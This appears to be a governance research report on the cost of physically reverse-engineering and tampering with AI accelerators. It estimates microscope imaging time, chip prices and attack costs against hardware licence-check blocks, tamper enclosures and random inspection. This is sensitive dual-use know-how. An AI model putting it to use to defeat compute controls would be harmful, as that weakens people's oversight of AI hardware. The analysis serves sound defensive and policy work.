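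The hard part is knowing which square millimetre to examine. *Analytical Cost Metrics* (2018), which uses die photographs to model chip area, describes marking out functional blocks as relatively easy compared with recovering gates. However, a licence check or signing circuit may not stand out from the surrounding logic.

A survey scan with 20 nm pixels could narrow the search, and one beam can cover the whole die in about two and a half days. The scan would not resolve individual wires in the lowest layers, but small memories would stand out, and a security block might contain some. Observing a chip's activity would also help, but this requires a second chip that still runs, along with cooling and optical equipment.

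Poor localisation makes the work much slower but still feasible. If the analyst can only narrow the block's location to an area of 20 square millimetres, one beam takes 43 days for 30 layers instead of 52 hours. The yield for the larger area is still 89 per cent.

The block also has to be understandable on its own. Its inputs and outputs may run across the die, so an analyst who sees only the block can learn what it computes without learning what its result controls. Long-distance signals mostly use the thick upper layers, where 40 nm pixels may be enough. At that pixel size, one beam can image one upper layer of the whole die in about 14 hours. An analyst could therefore combine a coarse map of the upper layers with a fine image of the block, which would take far less time than imaging the whole die at 4 nm. The two sets of images could come from different dies.

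### What the samples cost

NVIDIA publishes no list prices for its data-centre chips. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), which its publisher keeps up to date, put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000 and the B200 at $30,000 to $50,000. ThePricer cites a November 2026 catalogue that lists an eight-H200 server for about $318,000, or just under $40,000 per accelerator, including its share of the rest of the server.

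Suppose an analyst uses ten H100s to recover a whole die, with one for a cross-section, one for a floorplan, three for practice and five for the images. The ten chips would cost $250,000 to $400,000. *SoK* says the preparation and imaging equipment costs many millions of dollars. At $100 an hour, correcting the errors from a single sample would cost $60 million, and correcting those left by a three-way vote would cost $1.3 million to $7 million. The chips are therefore one of the smaller expenses, and buying more of them to reduce errors is clearly worth the money. Samples become a major cost only if every failure ends work on a die, because the analyst would then need 320 H100s, costing $8 million to $13 million.

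For a single block, the chips make up a much larger share of the cost. If a laboratory rents out its microscope for $300 an hour, which is also an assumption, 52 hours cost less than $16,000, well below the price of one new H100. Correcting the errors that remain after a vote would cost $10,000 at most. Delayering would add to the total, but the analyst might spend more on three or four accelerators than on taking them apart.

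Producing a sample costs NVIDIA far less. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates $2,900 for memory, $1,100 for packaging, about $1,000 for packages that fail and $900 for the two processor dies. An analyst recovering the processor's circuits needs the dies, which cost about $450 each. Epoch AI based the estimate on public reports and analysts' figures, and used ranges for uncertain inputs. For example, it assumed that 65 to 95 per cent of packages pass their final test and that 40 to 70 per cent of the dies on a wafer work. The cost of failed packages could therefore be from $420 to $1,700 per finished B200.

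Those failed packages are also a source of samples. Their dies and memory can't go into another product, but a bad solder joint doesn't change the processor's wiring. Someone with access to a factory's scrap could get hundreds of suitable dies for almost nothing, which would make even the 320-die case affordable. Manufacturers that want to keep a design secret have good reason to destroy their rejects and record the destruction.

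Outsiders may also find cheaper samples. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that a marketplace for used and refurbished chips opened in July. An analyst who only wants the layout doesn't need a working chip, and an accelerator with failed memory has little value to anyone else.

*Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's largest customers expect to pay over 15 per cent more for servers from early 2027 because of memory prices. For the ten H100s in the example, a 15 per cent rise would add at most $60,000, about the cost of 600 hours of staff time.

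## What practitioners and governance researchers estimate

Failure analysts and governance researchers have both published estimates of how hard it is to open these packages. The analysts base theirs on their daily work of opening packages to find faults. The governance researchers need to know whether a chip's owner could defeat a rule built into it, so they write about attackers, drawing mostly on workshops, interviews and other people's experiments.

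### A survey of failure analysts

*Failure Analysis in Transition* (Kottur, Takia and colleagues, June 2026) reports an anonymous survey, distributed across a broad set of organisations, that drew about 100 responses. Most of the researchers are at the University of Florida. Of the respondents, 22 per cent came from packaging companies, 19 per cent from companies that design chips without making them, and 16 per cent from failure-analysis laboratories. The rest included toolmakers, academics and materials suppliers. The paper doesn't report how many people were asked, so the response rate is unknown, and people with the worst problems may have been the most likely to answer.

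Hybrid bonding is the hardest new architecture to analyse today according to 54 per cent of respondents, while 24 per cent chose gate-all-around transistors and 14 per cent backside power wiring. In a random sample of 100 people, the margin of error on the first figure would be about 10 percentage points, so the size of the sample can't explain hybrid bonding's lead. The mix of respondents might explain it, because 69 per cent work on products that combine or stack several dies and only 35 per cent on advanced logic, and people who have never delayered a gate-all-around chip are unlikely to call it the hardest.

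Hybrid-bonded dies are hard to separate, but the respondents mainly reported difficulty detecting gaps and misalignment at the bond, cutting cross-sections without creating false defects, and handling warped wafers and dies. Someone copying the upper die's circuit can ignore the bond. The 54 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that hybrid bonding would keep a design secret.

The respondents' complaints about sample preparation are more relevant. They had difficulty delayering advanced wiring and its fragile insulation accurately, and preparing large samples consistently when the samples bow or warp. Kottur and colleagues don't count how many people raised each problem, but the answers suggest that warping and uneven layers affect working laboratories, not only the toolmakers who publish most of the measurements.

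For gate-all-around transistors, 56 per cent of respondents named damage during electrical probing as the main difficulty, and 44 per cent named keeping the device intact during delayering. For backside power, 75 per cent named probing from the back. These difficulties arise in measuring transistors that still work, so they are more relevant to attacks on a running chip than to photographing one that no longer needs to work.

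Asked what most needs improvement, 72 per cent of respondents chose non-destructive methods and 28 per cent chose destructive ones. Respondents also rated four ways to speed up their work, and automated sample preparation came last, at 6.56 out of 10. Existing sample preparation may be good enough for them, or they may want to avoid opening packages because it destroys evidence. Kottur and colleagues favour the second explanation, noting that exposing a structure can shift stress, smear interfaces and change the path of a crack.

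The full results in the survey's appendix are safer to quote than its summary table, which misprints three percentages as scores out of ten. The 54 per cent of respondents who called hybrid bonding the hardest of all appear as a rating of 5.4, which looks like middling difficulty. The table makes the same error with the 75 per cent for backside probing and the 83 per cent who want common data standards.

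The survey covered fault diagnosis, not attacks. Its published results include no working times, costs or preparation yields, so they can't replace the assumed success rates in a calculation of time and yield.

### Degrees of protection

O'Gara and colleagues define the terms that governance researchers use for physical protection. Hardware is tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the capabilities and budget to tamper with it. It is tamper-resistant if some of those attackers can't afford to tamper with it but others can. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but doesn't prevent it. Tamper-respondent measures act when sensors detect an attack, for example by deleting keys.

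By these definitions, the same enclosure can be tamper-proof against a thief but only tamper-resistant against a government. Tamper evidence depends on the inspector's access as well as on the hardware. Thinning a die removes silicon irreversibly, but an inspector may have to take off the cooler and the lid to see the change.

### Estimates of the difficulty

O'Gara and colleagues drew on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They argue that smaller circuitry, more metal layers and advanced packaging make it harder for an attacker to find and target a particular security feature, and also harder for a defender to find a Trojan, a malicious circuit hidden in the chip. The tests at Ruhr University Bochum only partly support the claim about Trojans, because better software later found the replaced cells that the inspectors had missed.

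They also warn that electron microscopes and ion-beam tools are getting cheaper. Existing protections have had little testing on AI chips, because most research has been on smart cards and microcontrollers, which use very little power. An enclosure for an accelerator has to block tools while dissipating hundreds of watts of heat.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design that would make physical attacks much more laborious. Thousands of small security blocks scattered across the die would each check for a current licence and stop an essential operation if there isn't one. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. The design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, primarily by a secret non-state project with a $1 billion budget and, more ambitiously, by a government.

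Petrie's argument depends partly on the number of blocks and partly on chips below 7 nm having features too fine for the most common circuit-editing tools. The second point is unclear because node names don't match feature sizes. The narrowest wires in TSMC's N5 process, for example, are about 14 nanometres wide. A tool's resolution also doesn't determine how often it can edit a circuit without damaging its neighbours, and Petrie gives no success rate.

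Jonathan Happel, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jonathan h, considers the work much less difficult. Happel estimated that modifying a chip would probably cost less than $1,000 and take about a day of preparation and less than an hour on a machine that universities rent out for $100 to $350 an hour. The preparation time comes from research on a Raspberry Pi microcontroller, in which the researchers read stored data but didn't change any circuits. When challenged on this, Happel replied that the same kind of machine does both jobs and that the estimate still seemed accurate.

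An accelerator is much larger, hotter and more warped than a microcontroller. Martin's thinning procedure alone takes five to six hours on a die less than half the size of an H100's, and comes after practice runs on other chips. If staff cost $100 an hour, eight hours of preparation and one hour on the machine come to $900 to $1,150, not counting failed attempts or the price of the accelerator. Happel also says the H100 is made on TSMC's 3 nm process, when it is made on one from the 5 nm family, though this error makes the chip look slightly harder to modify than it is. Happel's company, TamperSec, develops protective enclosures for AI hardware, so it benefits if customers believe attacks are cheap.

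Rental prices also don't reflect the skill required. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) says many universities rent out a similar machine from $50, but warns that using one takes a lot of training and expertise. The paper calls wiring an internal connection out to the surface "quite a challenging task", even on the pump's chip, which was made in a 250 nm process with five metal layers.

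*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which proposes an AI chip designed to make a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) harder to steal, gives a much higher figure. Citing work on cryptographic chips, it estimates that physically reverse-engineering the chip would cost $50,000 or more. The equipment would cost $500,000 to $2 million to buy, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. At those rates, $50,000 would cover five to ten days of rental, while removing 30 layers at one a day would cost $150,000 to $300,000. The estimate therefore looks low for a chip with as many layers as a current accelerator.

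In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think that governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the extra cost per device is hard to estimate. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and accepts that governments could edit circuits, probe them or reverse-engineer whole chips. Ansari gives no cost, but considers it "economically implausible" to do this to thousands of chips one by one.

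| Source | Task | Number of chips | Must they still work? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happel | Modify a circuit | One at a time | Yes | Under $1,000 each |
| *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* | Recover a model's weights | One design | No | $50,000 or more |
| Petrie | Bypass thousands of blocks per chip | 10,000 or more | Yes | Extremely complex; no cost given |
| Petrie and Aarne | Defeat the best enclosures | Any | Depends on the aim | Governments probably can; cost per device unknown |
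| Ansari | Edit or probe circuits | Thousands | Usually | Economically implausible |

### The first chip and the ten-thousandth

Much of the disagreement comes from pricing different tasks. The first successful attack on a design includes the cost of finding the right circuit, working out what it does and ruining chips for practice. Later attacks reuse that knowledge. If an attacker needs N working chips, the average cost of each is

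C = F/N + (P + c)/s

where F is the one-off cost of learning how to do it, P is the price of a chip, c is the cost of labour and machines for each attempt, and s is the share of chips that still work afterwards.

Suppose F is $10 million, P is $30,000 and c is Happel's $1,000. The figure for F is an assumption, and nobody has published a value of s for accelerators.

| Working chips needed | Cost per chip if half survive | Cost per chip if 95% survive |
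|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.06 million | $10.03 million |
| 10,000 | $63,000 | $33,600 |

For a single chip, nearly all the cost is in developing the method. For 10,000, the survival rate matters far more than the cost of labour, because every failure wastes a $30,000 accelerator. Even if half the chips broke, so that 10,000 successes took 20,000 attempts, the total would be $630 million, within the budget of Petrie's billion-dollar project. Cost would then not support Ansari's claim that such attacks are implausible, but staffing might, since 20,000 attempts, at a day's preparation each, would keep 80 trained teams busy for a year.

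That calculation assumes that one modification unlocks a chip. In Petrie's design, an attacker would have to disable most of the security blocks, or about 5,000 if the chip has 10,000. If each block takes one hour-long modification, machine time alone would cost $500,000 to $1.75 million per chip at Happel's rental prices, far more than buying another accelerator. Each modification would also need a 99.986 per cent chance of success for the chip to have an even chance of surviving all 5,000.

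An attacker could also avoid the physical work by exploiting a logical flaw common to every block or by stealing a licensing key. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block and dividing control of the keys to reduce these risks. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against glitches and against attacks that infer secrets from power use. The power-use attacks matter less for Petrie's main version, which stores no secret on the chip. Ansari judges that hardware off-switches still need research and development, and that no working prototype exists.

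The cost of an attack also depends on whether chips share secrets. If every chip of a design held the same key, an attacker could destroy several to extract it and then use it against all the others without opening them, at close to zero cost per additional chip. If each chip has a different key, the attacker has to repeat the extraction every time. Petrie therefore recommends that if a design needs secrets, each chip should have its own.

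Attackers may not need to open the package. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with hardware security experts, describes several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated leading companies' security features. In one, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high certification. Happel considers changing the circuits on the die the most advanced invasive attack and thinks simpler ones exist. Attackers can choose the cheapest method that works, so the cost of opening a chip is only an upper limit on the cost of defeating its protections.

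### Grading attackers and relying on evidence

Ansari proposes grading attackers instead of treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly attack software and firmware. Well-funded groups outside government could carry out selective physical attacks. Governments with failure-analysis laboratories could do almost anything to a few chips, but Ansari worries more that they would plant a backdoor during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

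For the first two groups, protection has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. For governments, Ansari would accept tamper evidence, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's system, where inspectors check that countries haven't diverted nuclear material. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford study, grades the chips instead and calls for the strongest assurance where a successful attack would do the most harm.

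*Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly concludes that, if inspectors examined chips at random, tamper evidence would be enough for secure boot, the check that lets a chip start only with approved software. How well this works depends on the number of altered chips. If 1,000 in a stock of 100,000 have been altered, a random sample of about 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only ten have been altered, the sample has to be about 26,000 for the same chance. Random inspection is therefore poor at catching the few altered chips that a laboratory could most easily produce, though it works well against the mass tampering that Ansari considers implausible.

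The inspection also has to leave the chip usable. Delayering 300 accelerators worth $30,000 each would destroy $9 million of hardware, and delayering 26,000 would destroy $780 million. Checking a seal or an enclosure costs much less, but it only works if an attacker can't open and reseal the seal or enclosure unnoticed. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated this way, although they think defeating the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without detection would be difficult.

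Tamper evidence deters only an owner who fears being caught. Petrie and Aarne consider it sufficient for verifying how chips have been used, but not for guaranteeing how they will be used. A government that has decided to leave an agreement can break the seals openly. To enforce the agreement in that case, the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator permanently before anyone could bypass the controls.

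Theft is another case in which evidence comes too late, because a company that discovers a break-in can't recall a copied model. The preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out protections against attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It calls for tamper protection for the computing cores and memory, where data is unencrypted during use, and notes that the makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. Unlike an owner evading a rule, who can take the chip to a laboratory, these attackers would first have to get into a guarded building.

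Independent tests could replace many of these judgments with measurements, but chip companies give outsiders little reason to run them. Academics interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. Rewards for reporting even a critical hardware flaw seldom exceed $100,000, about the price of three H100s.
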